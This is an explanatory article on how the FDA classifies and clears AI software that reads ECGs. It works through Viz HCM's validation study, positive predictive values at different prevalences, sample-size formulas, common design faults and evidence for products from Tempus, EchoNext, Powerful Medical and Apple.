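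The category excludes software that detects arrhythmias, but one of its codes covers software that predicts the risk of atrial fibrillation. Such software estimates a future risk rather than finding an arrhythmia in the current recording. EchoNext, which the FDA cleared on June 8, 2026, is harder to fit in. The category is defined by a single condition, yet the FDA (2026) put EchoNext under six of its codes. *FDA-cleared AI tool flags hidden heart disease from a standard ECG* (Shryock, 2026) reports six indications, including heart failure, valve disease and pulmonary hypertension. The FDA seems to have applied "single condition" to each output separately. That is workable, but a product with six possible alerts gives a doctor more chances of a false alarm than a product with one.

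### What the FDA published in September 2026

The FDA assigned the number 21 CFR 870.2380 in 2023 and used it in every clearance letter, but the regulation itself remained missing from the Code of Federal Regulations. In January 2026, Innolitics' *Cardiovascular Machine Learning-Based Notification Software* noted that the regulation "does not seem to exist yet". In July, it was still absent from *Cardiovascular Monitoring Devices* (2026) in the eCFR, the continuously updated online edition of the Code.

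The classification order appeared in the Federal Register on September 11, 2026, as document 2026-18612, and took effect the same day. The classification itself had applied since August 3, 2023, according to Blankenship (2026) in a personal finance site article, *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions*. The title could mislead, because the rules for makers were three years old.

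Notification software had been in class II and subject to special controls since the grant, and any company could cite Viz HCM as a predicate. Apple's 2025 submission relied on the special controls "established in 21 CFR 870.2380" a year before that section was published. Publication added the classification to the federal rules, so a developer or a hospital's lawyer can now find it without knowing about the Viz HCM decision.

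The FDA often publishes a device's classification years after granting its De Novo request. It granted the request for the ejection fraction software on February 24, 2023, and published the classification more than three years later, in June 2026. The delay was just as long for Apple's ECG app, according to Citeline's *FDA Codifies Down-Classification For Devices Such As The Apple Watch ECG App*.

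### What breakthrough designation does and does not do

Press releases often announce that the FDA has given a product "breakthrough device designation". The designation gives the maker help with its application, but the maker still needs a clearance, grant or approval before it can sell the product.

Congress created the Breakthrough Devices Program in the 21st Century Cures Act. A device can qualify if it could provide more effective treatment or diagnosis of a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition. It must also meet one of four criteria: it represents a breakthrough technology, it has no approved or cleared alternative, it offers significant advantages over the alternatives, or its availability is in patients' best interest. Because the FDA can decide before the maker has finished its clinical study, it requires only a reasonable expectation of benefit.

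A designated company gets more frequent contact with the reviewers and priority in the review queue, and it can agree on its study design with them in advance. The FDA may also let it collect some of the data after the product goes on sale, where the law permits. The legal standard stays the same. A 510(k) applicant must still show substantial equivalence and meet every special control, and De Novo and PMA applicants must still provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness.

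AccurKardia's products show how FDA clearance differs from breakthrough designation. The company has clearance for AccurECG, which analyzes ECG recordings, so a hospital could buy it for patient care. Its software that screens ECGs for aortic stenosis has breakthrough designation, which Medical Device Network reported would speed up the company's future applications. In June 2026, however, the company's notice on Business Wire still described that software as for research use only, without FDA clearance or approval, so a hospital could not buy it for patient care.

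### Do chains of predicates weaken the evidence?

Critics of the 510(k) route object that small differences add up. The FDA compares device B with device A, then C with B, then D with C. Each pair may be similar enough to pass, while D has little in common with A, the only device directly shown to be safe and effective. In 2011 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine concluded that the 510(k) process could not reliably screen moderate-risk devices for safety and effectiveness, and recommended that the FDA replace it.

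Apple's hypertension feature shows that a device can differ greatly from its immediate predicate. It differs from Viz HCM, its predicate, in disease, sensor, user and setting. Apple reported 41.2% sensitivity and 92.3% specificity, against 68.4% and 99.1% for Viz HCM, so Apple's feature misses a larger share of cases and gives false alarms to a larger share of people without the condition. But its alerts are much more likely to be right, with a positive predictive value of 70.9% compared with 13.7%, because hypertension is common and hypertrophic cardiomyopathy is rare. These differences make it hard to say what "as safe and effective as the predicate" means for the two products.

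A regulation can also cover devices that its name doesn't suggest. In March 2026 the FDA used a regulation named for "lesions suspicious of cancer" to clear GE software that assesses aortic stenosis on heart ultrasound (FDA, 2026). Companies can use a shorter submission, the "Special 510(k)", for changes to their own cleared devices. Innolitics counted 12 of these among the AI clearances of the second quarter of 2026. Together, the changes affected model outputs, patient populations and the way the software fits into clinical work.

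Defenders of the system reply that the special controls for a category like notification software require each later product's model to be tested on independent data from representative patients, so its maker can't rely on the first product's evidence. Apple could not use Viz.ai's study and had to run its own on watch wearers. If every product must pass its own clinical test, it matters less how much the fifth differs from the first.

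This reply is convincing for notification software, though the special controls specify a kind of study without setting a minimum accuracy. The maker must justify its performance goals in light of the risks of follow-up testing, so preventing standards from slipping depends on the FDA's judgment of each justification.

The regulations for the older categories set much weaker evidence requirements. The electrocardiograph and the programmable diagnostic computer are in class II under the label "performance standards", a term from before 1990, when Congress introduced special controls. The FDA never wrote mandatory standards for these devices, and their regulations do not require a clinical study of an AI model. Reviewers can still request one, guided by FDA guidance and voluntary technical standards. How strong the evidence for rhythm-interpretation software must be therefore depends more on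 the individual review than on a published rule.

Special controls are also less effective if no one outside the company checks compliance before a product goes on sale. In December 2025 the FDA requested comments on exempting several types of radiology AI from the 510(k) requirement, including software for detection, diagnosis and triage (Federal Register, 2025). It listed a further notice on the subject in September 2026. An exempt device would still have to meet its special controls, but only its maker would verify this before the device is used on patients. The notices do not cover ECG software.

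## Designing the clinical validation study

The clinical special controls for notification software in effect require one study. The maker collects ECGs from patients whose diagnosis doctors have already established, runs the finished software on the recordings and counts its errors. Viz.ai had done this for Viz HCM, its software for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (HCM), before the controls existed. The FDA then set out the controls in its decision granting the company's request (DEN230003) and summarized the study in the same document, so later applicants can read the rules alongside a study the agency accepted.

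### What the controls require

The test recordings must be real-world data from a representative patient population. In practice, this means ECGs from ordinary care, including those with loose electrodes and muscle noise, recorded on the machines and in the kinds of patients that the label will cover. The FDA wants the test to span the range of data quality that the software is likely to encounter, so a maker who removes noisy recordings should expect to explain how the product will handle them in a hospital. The controls do not require the maker to recruit patients and follow them over time, so stored recordings are acceptable.

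These recordings must be independent of the data used in training and development. A neural network can partly memorize its training examples, so its accuracy on familiar ECGs can overstate its accuracy on new ones. The test set must also contain enough cases from each important group for the maker to estimate performance in that group with a confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. These groups include demographic groups, patients with other illnesses that could cause errors, and recordings from different equipment.

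The test data must come from at least three geographically diverse sites, none of which supplied training data. Hospitals differ in their ECG machines, filter settings and referral patterns, and a model can learn these site-specific patterns along with the signs of disease. The FDA does not define "geographically diverse" by distance, region or patient mix.

The study protocol must describe how the maker determined who truly had the condition, in both the training data and the test data. The controls prescribe no particular reference standard. The choice is fairly easy for low ejection fraction, because an echocardiogram produces a number, but harder for HCM. The guideline definition used in *Artificial Intelligence for the Detection of Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy From Standard Electrocardiogram* (Park, Kermanshahchi and colleagues, 2026) requires a heart wall at least 15 millimeters thick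 at its thickest point, or 13 millimeters in a patient with a family history or a genetic diagnosis, with no other explanation for the thickening. High blood pressure, a narrowed aortic valve, athletic training and cardiac amyloidosis can all cause similar thickening. According to the review *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases*, one research group applied wall-thickness criteria to heart scans, while another relied on diagnosis codes for one of its test cohorts. Sensitivity measured against wall thickness is not directly comparable with sensitivity measured against diagnosis codes.

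A performance goal is usually a minimum that the lower bound of the confidence interval must exceed. Makers set their own goals and justify them by the risks of follow-up testing, reasoning that a false positive does as much harm as the test that follows it. A maker can defend a fair number of false positives if the next test is an echocardiogram, which is physically harmless, but the same false-positive rate could be indefensible if the usual next step were cardiac catheterization.

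The maker must also show that the output stays consistent over the full range of inputs, either within the clinical study or with equivalent data. It must report objective measures such as sensitivity and specificity, with separate results for each study site, relevant demographic group and type of recording equipment, because software that works well on average can still work badly in one group.

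### How Viz.ai ran its study

Viz.ai trained its model on 831,329 ECGs from 301,106 patients in the United States, Israel, Germany and Brazil. About 4,500 of those patients had hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (HCM). The company tested the model on records from July 2017 to June 2022 at three Massachusetts hospitals, two in the Boston area and one in Salem.

The company first sorted patients by diagnosis code, the label a hospital attaches to a record for billing and statistics. One cardiologist per patient then reviewed the chart and any available heart scans to confirm or correct the label. If the chart and scans of a supposedly healthy patient showed HCM, that patient moved to the HCM group. The study excluded ECGs with a pacemaker or a corrupt lead. Because the study was retrospective, it changed nobody's care, and the hospitals' ethics board waived consent.

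This produced 3,196 ECGs, 291 of them from patients with HCM. The FDA's counts for the three hospitals add up as follows.

| | HCM | No HCM |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 199 | 25 |
| Not flagged | 92 | 2,880 |

Sensitivity was 68.4% (199 of 291 patients; 95% confidence interval, 62.8% to 73.5%), and specificity was 99.1% (2,880 of 2,905). *Detection of Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy on Electrocardiogram using Artificial Intelligence* (Hillis and Ho, 2024) reports the same accuracy from 293 patients with HCM and 2,912 without, nine more in total than the FDA counted.

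A retrospective design was almost unavoidable. If one adult in 500 has HCM, Viz.ai would have had to test about 145,500 unselected adults and obtain a reliable diagnosis for each to find 291 cases.

### From the study to 100,000 patients

The table seems to supply a PPV as well, since 199 of the 224 flags were correct, or 89%. But HCM made up 9.1% of the sample, about 45 times the 0.2% prevalence that the FDA's summary uses for PPV. A realistic PPV requires applying the study's error rates to a population with the right mix of patients. For 100,000 adults at 0.2% prevalence, the steps are:

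1. 200 people have HCM. The software flags 68.4% of them, which gives 137 true flags and 63 missed cases.
2. 99,800 people do not have HCM. The software flags 25 in every 2,905 of them, or 0.86%, which gives 859 false flags.
3. The total is 996 flags, and 137 of them are right. PPV is 137 / 996, or about 13.7%.

Repeating the calculation with the rounded specificity of 99.1% gives 13.2% instead, because at this prevalence the rounding difference of 0.04 percentage points adds about 40 false flags.

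The same calculation at higher prevalences gives very different answers.

| Prevalence | People with HCM | True flags | Missed cases | False flags | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 200 | 137 | 63 | 859 | 13.7% |
| 0.5% | 500 | 342 | 158 | 856 | 28.5% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 684 | 316 | 852 | 44.5% |

From the top row to the bottom row, true flags and missed cases both increase fivefold, while false flags hardly change. At 1% prevalence, a doctor would find HCM in nearly half of flagged patients, compared with about one in seven at 0.2%.

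It is not obvious which row fits a given hospital. *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* puts the prevalence of HCM between 1 in 200 and 1 in 500, and Park and colleagues cite estimates of up to 1.4% of adults. The table also assumes the same sensitivity and specificity everywhere. A heart clinic may have more HCM than the general population, but it will also have more patients with high blood pressure or diseased valves. These patients are harder to tell apart from HCM patients, so the clinic's false-alarm rate could be higher than the study's. The software will also flag some patients whose HCM is already in their chart. In later clinical use, 5% of flagged ECGs came from patients with previously undiagnosed HCM, according to Cleveland Clinic's *AI-Enhanced ECG Analysis Shows Strong Accuracy in Detecting Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy*.

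The FDA gives a confidence interval of 10.1% to 19.9% for the PPV at 0.2% prevalence. Most of that uncertainty comes from the 25 false flags. Even the narrow confidence interval for specificity, 98.7% to 99.4%, corresponds to a range of about 600 to 1,300 false flags per 100,000 people. A maker who wants a precise PPV for a rare disease therefore needs many patients without the disease.

Viz.ai accepted a low sensitivity to keep false flags down. In the study by Park and colleagues, the software flagged an ECG only if it scored above 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. Park and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which neural networks for detecting HCM had a pooled sensitivity of 89% and specificity of 88%. At 0.2% prevalence, software with those figures would find 178 of the 200 cases, 41 more than Viz HCM, but would raise almost 12,000 false flags instead of 859, for a PPV of about 1.5%. Each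 additional patient found would come with about 270 more false flags. A maker can use this kind of comparison to justify its performance goals.

### How many positive cases are enough

Only patients with the disease contribute to sensitivity, so the size of that group determines how precisely a study can measure it. A common approximation for a 95% confidence interval gives the number of positive cases needed:

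n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected sensitivity and d is the margin of error the maker will accept on either side, both as fractions. With an expected sensitivity of 68.4% and a margin of five percentage points, n is 1.96² × 0.684 × 0.316 / 0.0025, which rounds up to 333.

| Margin of error | Positive cases needed | Unselected adults needed to find them, at 0.2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
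| ± 10 points | 84 | 42,000 |
| ± 5 points | 333 | 166,500 |
| ± 3 points | 923 | 461,500 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. Viz.ai's 291 cases give a margin of about 5.3 points, which matches the interval the FDA reported.

The margin of error also affects whether a study succeeds. Suppose a maker has promised that the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity will be above 60%. With 291 cases and an observed sensitivity of 68.4%, the lower end is 62.8% and the study passes. With 50 cases and the same observed sensitivity, the lower end drops to about 55% and the study fails.

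Each subgroup needs its own sample size calculation. The Viz HCM test set contained 109 Asian patients, and the software flagged 11 of the 15 who had HCM. This sensitivity of 73.3% is higher than the overall figure, but its confidence interval runs from 47.6% to 89.5%, so the software could plausibly miss anywhere from one in ten to half of Asian patients with HCM. Detecting one patient more or fewer would change the estimate by almost seven percentage points. Estimating sensitivity to within ten percentage points would have required about 76 Asian patients with HCM, five times as many as the study had.

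Only seven patients with HCM were Hispanic. The software found all seven, and the FDA's table gives a confidence interval for sensitivity of 59.6% to 105.0%. Sensitivity cannot exceed 100%; the upper limit comes from an approximation that is unreliable with so few patients. Viz.ai described performance in the published study as "consistent across various racial backgrounds". The results do not contradict this, but with only 15 Asian and 31 Black patients in the HCM-positive group, the study would probably have missed all but a very large difference.

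### Checking the study against the rules

The three hospitals meet the minimum number of sites, but they are not very geographically diverse, since all are in eastern Massachusetts. In its summary, the FDA defends the choice by noting that the two Boston-area sites have racially and ethnically diverse populations, that Salem is mostly white or Latino, and that the share of Hispanic residents around all three is similar to the national share. But 77% of the patients in the test were white, and 177 of the 3,196 (5.5%) were recorded as Hispanic, although Hispanic people are close to a fifth of the US population. The control requires a representative patient population, and the makeup of the area around a hospital is weak evidence of who is in its ECG archive.

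The summary also does not name the American hospitals that supplied the training data, so outside readers have to trust that the FDA checked that the Massachusetts sites were separate from them.

Sensitivity was 73.9% and 70.1% at the two Boston-area hospitals and 57.5% in Salem. Chance could explain this difference. If the software were equally sensitive at all three sites, a spread this wide would still appear about 6% of the time with these numbers of patients. The area under the curve (AUC) was also lower in Salem, at 0.948 compared with 0.982 and 0.986. AUC is the probability that the software gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it. A community hospital considering buying the software would want to know why the results were lower in Salem, but the summary doesn't explain this.

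The difference between the sexes is harder to attribute to chance. The software detected HCM in 114 of 152 men (75.0%) and 85 of 139 women (61.2%). If its true sensitivity were the same in both sexes, a gap this large would appear in only about 1% of studies of this size. In a later study, Park and colleagues also found lower sensitivity in women (24 of 54, or 44%) than in men (63 of 96, or 66%). That difference was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for age, race, wall thickness and the pattern of thickening, so differences in the disease itself may account for part of it.

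In the FDA's figures, AUC was slightly higher in women (0.979) than in men (0.971), and women also had fewer false flags. The model therefore seems to distinguish patients with HCM from those without it about as well in women as in men, but women's scores tend to be lower, so fewer of them reach the single threshold. A lower threshold for women would find more of their cases but also raise more false flags. The special controls require a maker to report a gap like this one but set no limit on its size.

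The reference standard is the weakest part of the study. A second cardiologist reviewed only 60 of the 3,196 cases, and the summary does not report how often the two reviewers agreed. Patients were classified as not having HCM if their charts did not mention it, and not all of them had a scan. According to the summary, the cardiologists confirmed HCM using either the Cornell or the Sokolow-Lyon criteria. Both identify thickened heart muscle from the height of the waves on an ECG, and neither is specific to HCM. If the reviewers applied them as described, they used the ECG to help decide who had HCM, and the software was then tested on the same ECG. Patients whose HCM barely showed on the ECG would have been less likely to enter the positive group, which would inflate the measured sensitivity. The reviewers also had charts and scans, so it is hard to tell how large the effect was.

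Park and colleagues used a stricter reference standard. They tested the software on patients at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles whose HCM had been confirmed by both a cardiac MRI scan and a physician's review. It flagged 87 of 150, a sensitivity of 58% (confidence interval 50.0% to 65.6%). Three of the eight authors work for Viz.ai, which makes the low figure more believable. The lower result does not prove that the original labels were wrong, because the hospital and its patients were also different. The study does show that diagnosis codes alone can be unreliable. Of 102 patients whom the researchers initially excluded, 40 had a code reserved for HCM in their records but had thickened hearts for some other reason.

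The FDA reports that Viz.ai analyzed its software's performance by make of ECG machine, other ECG findings and other illnesses, but the agency's public summary does not include the results. It does include sensitivity for obstructive and non-obstructive HCM, the forms with and without blocked blood flow, which was almost identical at 68.3% and 68.5%. A hospital with a different make of ECG machine has to ask the company for the results on that machine.

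### Why the FDA accepted the balance of benefit and risk

The FDA named false negatives as the primary risk, since a patient with HCM could be told that the disease is unlikely. It judged that the clinical testing was sufficient to predict how the software would perform in the intended patients. It then stated that specificity was "sufficiently high to address the risk of false negatives". This may be a drafting error, because specificity does not measure how many cases the software misses.

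A better argument is that Viz HCM runs alongside normal care, so most of the 63 patients it would miss in every 100,000 would have gone undetected anyway. That holds only if doctors follow the label's warning not to be reassured by a negative result. Doctors may be tempted to ignore the warning because a negative result lowers the chance of HCM from 1 in 500 to roughly 1 in 1,570.

The FDA accepted the many false alarms because follow-up carries little risk and hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (HCM) is otherwise hard to diagnose. At 0.2% prevalence, doctors would follow up about seven flagged patients for each one with HCM, compared with about 500 if they sent patients for scans at random.

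The FDA weighed the risk of the follow-up tests but did not discuss their cost, which may matter more to a hospital. Park and colleagues warn that in large-scale screening, even a small increase in false positives could overwhelm a health system's clinics and lead to unnecessary MRI scans and specialist visits. A hospital that records ECGs from 100,000 patients a year would have to find room for almost a thousand extra assessments, and the FDA's decision leaves the hospital to judge whether 137 detected cases justify them.

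### Common design faults and how to spot them

**Leakage** occurs when information about the test patients reaches the model during development. Viz.ai's archive held nearly three ECGs per patient. If a developer splits such an archive by recording, one patient's ECGs can end up in both the training set and the test set, and the model can score well by recognizing patients it was trained on. Viz.ai kept each patient's ECGs in a single part of its development data, assigned using a code computed from an anonymous patient number.

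A reader should look for a statement that the developer split the data by patient, and for separate counts of patients and recordings. Results from a held-out part of the training hospitals' archive are weaker evidence than results from hospitals the developer never used. Leakage can also happen gradually, when a team tests successive versions on the same data and keeps the best one. That team has used the test set for development, even if no ECG appears in both the training and test sets. A reader should therefore also look for a statement that the team finalized the model before opening the test data.

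**Enriched samples** contain a much larger share of sick patients than the software will meet in practice. They are legitimate for measuring sensitivity and often necessary, as the figures above show, but it is a mistake to quote a PPV or an overall accuracy directly from one. A reader can check for enrichment by comparing the proportion of positive cases in the sample with the disease's prevalence. Overall accuracy is a poor guide even without enrichment. Viz HCM classified 96.3% of the ECGs in its study correctly, but at 0.2% prevalence a program that never flagged anyone would be right 99.8% of the time.

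The choice of patients without the disease can distort a result just as much. Park and colleagues reported 100% specificity and 100% PPV, but their comparison group was 83 people whose MRI scans showed no heart muscle disease. They acknowledge that the software did not have to distinguish HCM from conditions that resemble it. With no false positives among only 83 people, the actual false-positive rate could still be as high as 4.4%, which would mean about 4,400 false positives in 100,000 people and a PPV below 3%. Readers should check whether the group without the disease includes people with high blood pressure, valve disease and other conditions likely to be mistaken for HCM.

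**Missing reference tests** are common because doctors order scans for people they already suspect of having a disease. A developer who keeps only patients with both an ECG and a scan will therefore study a sicker group than the software will screen. If the developer instead counts everyone without a scan as healthy, some people with undiagnosed disease will be mislabeled. Park and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 85% of Americans with HCM are undiagnosed. At 0.2% prevalence, about five of the 2,905 patients in Viz.ai's negative group could have had it. Any of them the software flagged would be wrongly counted as false positives, and any it missed as true negatives. Five patients would barely change the specificity, but the study had only 25 false positives, so reclassifying three or four of them would noticeably raise the PPV.

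The relevant details are usually in the description of how patients entered the study. A well-reported study states how many people were eligible, how many had the reference test and whether both groups had the same one. It also gives the time between the ECG and the scan, since the heart can change. Phrases such as "imaging where available" or "no diagnosis code" mean that at least some patients did not have the reference test.

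Choosing a threshold after seeing the test results makes software look more accurate than it will be in practice. The developer can try every possible threshold and report the one with the most attractive combination of sensitivity and specificity. Part of that performance is due to chance in that particular group of patients and will not carry over to the next hospital. A reader should look for the threshold itself, a statement that the developer chose it before the test, and the same value in other studies of the product. For Viz HCM, Park and colleagues report a threshold of 0.84, describe it as prespecified, and cite another recent study that used it.

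An AUC summarizes performance over all thresholds, but a hospital has to work with one, so a paper that reports only an AUC doesn't show how well the software performs at that threshold. In Park and colleagues' study, the software had a high AUC of 0.946 but missed 63 of the 150 patients with HCM at the threshold the product used.

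## How the evidence changes with the claim

Viz.ai could test its software on stored ECGs because hospital records already held each patient's diagnosis. Other claims need different evidence. A program that labels heartbeats needs a correct label for every beat, and a watch feature needs data from people wearing the watch at home.

### Rhythm analysis

For rhythm software, the reference standard is an expert's reading of the same trace. Makers usually test on public databases in which cardiologists have marked and labelled every beat. The best known, the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, holds 48 half-hour recordings with about 110,000 labelled beats. A US standard, ANSI/AAMI EC57, fixes the method of comparison:

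1. The software processes each recording and produces its own list of beats, with a time and a label for each.
2. A comparison program pairs each beat on that list with one on the experts' list if the two lie within 150 milliseconds of each other.
3. An expert's beat without a partner counts as a miss, and a software beat without a partner counts as a false detection.
4. The maker reports sensitivity and "positive predictivity", the equivalent of PPV for beats. It does so for all heartbeats and again for particular types, such as extra beats that start in the ventricles.

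Makers do not report specificity for finding heartbeats, because nobody can count the moments at which no beat occurred.

AccurKardia's AccurECG 2.0, which the FDA cleared on December 22, 2025, shows how little of this testing may become public. The software analyzes single-lead strips of 10 to 33 seconds from monitors worn by outpatients. Walter's *FDA clears next-generation platform for AI-enabled ECG evaluations* reports that it distinguishes 13 rhythms, including atrial fibrillation and ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm. The FDA's published summary lists tests under EC57 and under the algorithm section of IEC 60601-2-47, the standard for wearable ECG systems. AccurKardia also compared the software with its predicate, the previous version of AccurECG. The company had rewritten the program in a new language for a new operating system, so it mainly had to show that the results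 had not changed. For every parameter, the 95% confidence interval lay within a margin that AccurKardia had specified.

The summary gives neither the margin nor any sensitivity figures, and it describes no clinical study. It tells a hospital that version 2.0 performs much like its predecessor, but not how well either version performs. *AccurKardia wins FDA clearance for next-generation ECG analysis system* (Shryock, 2026) reports 99% accuracy, which does not appear in the FDA's document. That figure is hard to use without knowing whether it refers to beats, recordings or patients.

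Many products have been cleared through a similar chain of predicates. In October 2026 Monebo announced the clearance of its Kinetic Software Library, a set of ECG functions that other manufacturers build into their devices. According to Hodson (2026), 51 clearances trace back through their predicates to Monebo's earlier libraries.

The public databases have weaknesses. The MIT-BIH recordings come from only 47 people and date from the 1970s, and any developer can download them and tune an algorithm to them, even unintentionally. Some makers also test on private data. According to Innolitics, AliveCor tested rhythm software on its own ECG database as well as the EC57 databases. Testing on stored recordings is still defensible for rhythm software used by professionals, since a clinician can check the trace and overrule the program.

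### Hidden disease

For a disease that is invisible on the ECG, the reference standard is another test, and the cost and risk of that test largely determine what kind of study is possible. The FDA's summaries for three recent products report these results:

| Product and claim | Test patients | Reference standard | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempus ECG-Low EF: low ejection fraction | 14,924 at 4 US sites | Echocardiogram | 86% | 83% | 38% |
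| Tempus ECG-PH: pulmonary hypertension | 1,016 at 3 US sites | Right-heart catheter or echocardiogram | 87.9% | 71.5% | 15.5%, at an assumed prevalence of 5.6% |
| EchoNext: any structural heart disease | 102,219 in 4 US and Canadian health systems | Echocardiogram | 73.7% | 75.2% | 61.6% |

**Tempus ECG-Low EF** had the easiest reference standard, because an echocardiogram report normally includes the ejection fraction. According to the FDA, Tempus used one ECG per patient, recorded in the 30 days before the scan. It had promised that the lower end of each confidence interval would exceed 80%, and the results were 84% for sensitivity and 82% for specificity. The training data were 97% White and the test data 79% White, so the test was harder than one on patients similar to the training group.

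A PPV of 38% implies that about 11% of the test patients had a low ejection fraction. That share is high because doctors had sent all of them for a scan. If only 5% had a low ejection fraction, the same error rates would give a PPV of about 21%.

Tempus ECG-PH had to be checked against a much less convenient reference test. To diagnose pulmonary hypertension, a doctor typically passes a thin tube, called a catheter, through a vein into the right side of the heart and measures the pressure in the lung arteries. Few healthy people have had this done. In the FDA summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Tempus ECG-PH* (2026), 756 of the 1,016 patients had pulmonary hypertension. The published percentages imply that catheter measurements confirmed normal pressure in only 46 of the others.

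Tempus filled the gap with patients who had only an echocardiogram, which estimates the pressure from the speed of blood leaking back through a heart valve. It counted patients as diseased if that speed was above 3.4 meters a second, and as healthy if it was 2.8 or below and the rest of the scan looked normal. Patients between those speeds fitted neither definition, and leaving out borderline patients makes it easier for the software to tell diseased patients from healthy ones. Sensitivity was 96.8% in the echocardiogram group, compared with 85.6% in the catheter group.

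The choice of threshold also raises the reported sensitivity. The label covers patients with a mean pressure above 20 mmHg, but the 87.9% figure counts catheterized patients as diseased only at 25 mmHg or above. At the label's threshold, sensitivity is 82.7%. The difference comes from 129 patients with pressures between the two thresholds, of whom the software flagged 74, or 57%. These are the mildest cases, which a tool for early detection should be good at finding.

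At the higher threshold, the software missed 3% of patients with a body mass index below 25 (4 of 118) and 15% of those with an index of 30 or more (58 of 383). A gap that wide would very rarely occur by chance, and more than half of the patients in the study were in the heavier group. The summary nevertheless reports "no clinically significant differences" between subgroups.

Tempus set goals of 70% sensitivity and 60% specificity for this product, lower than its goals for ECG-Low EF. The summary does not justify these goals, but the label limits the harm of a false alarm by warning doctors not to order catheterization based on the software's result alone. The label also rules out repeat testing within 12 months. The summary says that Tempus has not validated serial testing, and repeated tests would give a healthy patient several chances of a false alarm.

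**EchoNext** has the largest study and the broadest claim. According to the FDA, its sensitivity was 80.1% for a weak left ventricle, 54.9% for aortic stenosis and 48.2% for severe thickening of the left ventricle. Across all conditions, the software missed about 9,300 of the 35,548 patients with structural heart disease and flagged about 16,500 patients without it.

More than a third of the test patients were ill, so the PPV of 61.6% will not hold in routine screening. The summary recalculates PPV for some conditions. For leaking heart valves, it falls from 42.2% at the study's prevalence of 16.4% to 16.0% at a prevalence of 5%. The summary describes the study's design inconsistently, as "retrospective" in one place and "prospectively enrolled" in another. The difference matters because a company that starts from stored records can see more of the data before it settles the study's rules.

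EchoNext also detects pulmonary hypertension, with 64.1% sensitivity and 81.1% specificity. A hospital cannot use these numbers to rank it against Tempus ECG-PH, because EchoNext's maker relied on echocardiograms alone, kept borderline patients in the study, and used a different cutoff to define the disease.

All three studies measured the software by itself. Results in a hospital also depend on how doctors use the output. AJMC (2025) reported a comparison in which cardiologists who read ECGs with EchoNext's help reached 69.2% accuracy, while the model alone reached 77.3%. The doctors apparently overruled the model in many cases where it was right.

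### Heart attacks

When notification software misses a case, the patient usually gets the same care they would have had without it. A miss can do more harm when a patient arrives with chest pain and doctors use the ECG to decide what to do in the next few minutes. In an acute heart attack with a blocked coronary artery, heart muscle dies until doctors reopen the artery. A false negative can leave the patient in a waiting room, or in a small hospital that does not perform the procedure. A maker therefore cannot accept low sensitivity to reduce false alarms, as Viz.ai did. False alarms still matter, because they call out an emergency team and may expose the patient to an unnecessary invasive procedure.

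In September 2026 the FDA granted Powerful Medical's De Novo request for its Queen of Hearts software. The software looks for ST-elevation heart attacks and for "equivalent" patterns, which can indicate a blocked artery without the classic ST elevation, according to MedIndexer's *Powerful Medical's AI heart attack detection model secures FDA approval* (2026). An ECG reading is a poor reference standard for this claim because the software is supposed to find heart attacks that readers overlook. Powerful Medical took its training labels from laboratory tests and coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries.

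The main US evidence comes from more than 1,000 patients treated as emergencies for a suspected heart attack at three centers in Boston, Sacramento and Houston. Powerful Medical's *AI-Powered Electrocardiogram Improves Heart Attack Detection and Could Help Save Lives Faster* (2025) reports that the software identified 92% of the true heart attacks on the first ECG, compared with 71% for standard triage. False alarms fell from 42% to 8%.

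Every patient in the study had set off an emergency response, so each one without a heart attack was a false alarm. The 42% is presumably the share of all patients who were false alarms, which would mean that 580 of every 1,000 had a heart attack. Standard triage recognized about 412 of those heart attacks on the first ECG, and the software recognized about 534. The 168 patients whom standard triage missed on the first ECG still received emergency treatment, but later than they could have, so the software's benefit in this study is mostly earlier recognition.

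The way patients entered the study biases both comparisons. The sample includes every false alarm that staff raised at these centers, but no patients for whom staff correctly raised no alarm and the software might have raised one. This makes the software's false-alarm rate look better than it would among all patients with chest pain. The sample also leaves out heart attacks that nobody recognized in time to treat as an emergency, which makes standard triage look better than it is. A study of all patients arriving with chest pain would avoid both problems, but it would need a way to establish the diagnosis in people who never have an angiogram.

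Powerful Medical (2025) also advertises "twice the sensitivity of the current standard of care", but in these results the sensitivity was only about 1.3 times as high (92% versus 71%).

By granting the De Novo request, the FDA also accepted that general and special controls can manage the risk of a missed heart attack without premarket approval. The software's authorized role appears to be limited, because Powerful Medical (2026) says the product detects heart attacks "requiring urgent cardiologist review", so a specialist still decides on treatment. The grant alone does not show which study persuaded the FDA or how the agency judged the missed cases. A buyer can check the decision summary and the special controls for that, and should treat the 92% as the company's figure. A randomized trial in Turkey is testing whether the software helps patients.

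### Consumer features

A watch wearer has no training in interpreting a result, and often no clinician nearby to help. The maker therefore has to show that the software works on recordings wearers make themselves, and that wearers understand what it displays.

Apple claims that its ECG app, which received its De Novo grant in 2018, can classify heart rhythm, and a cardiologist can check that claim. Apple therefore tested the app against simultaneous 12-lead ECGs read by cardiologists. In about 600 people, the app's published sensitivity for atrial fibrillation was 98.3%, and its specificity for normal rhythm was 99.6%. Both figures exclude the 12.2% of recordings that the app could not classify. If atrial fibrillation recordings were unclassifiable at the same rate, the app identified about 86% of them on the first attempt.

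The special controls for this type of app also require the maker to run usability tests showing that people can operate the app from its instructions alone, interpret the result correctly and know when to seek medical care. The maker of EchoNext, a prescription product, tested usability with 15 representative users.

The claim for Apple's hypertension feature is harder to support, because blood pressure varies from hour to hour and a single reading is weak evidence of hypertension. According to the FDA, Apple enrolled 2,229 people without a diagnosis of hypertension and asked them to wear a watch for 30 days while measuring their blood pressure with a home cuff. The main analysis covered the 1,863 who supplied at least 15 days of usable data. The study had to be prospective because no hospital archive holds a month of wrist-sensor data alongside daily cuff readings.

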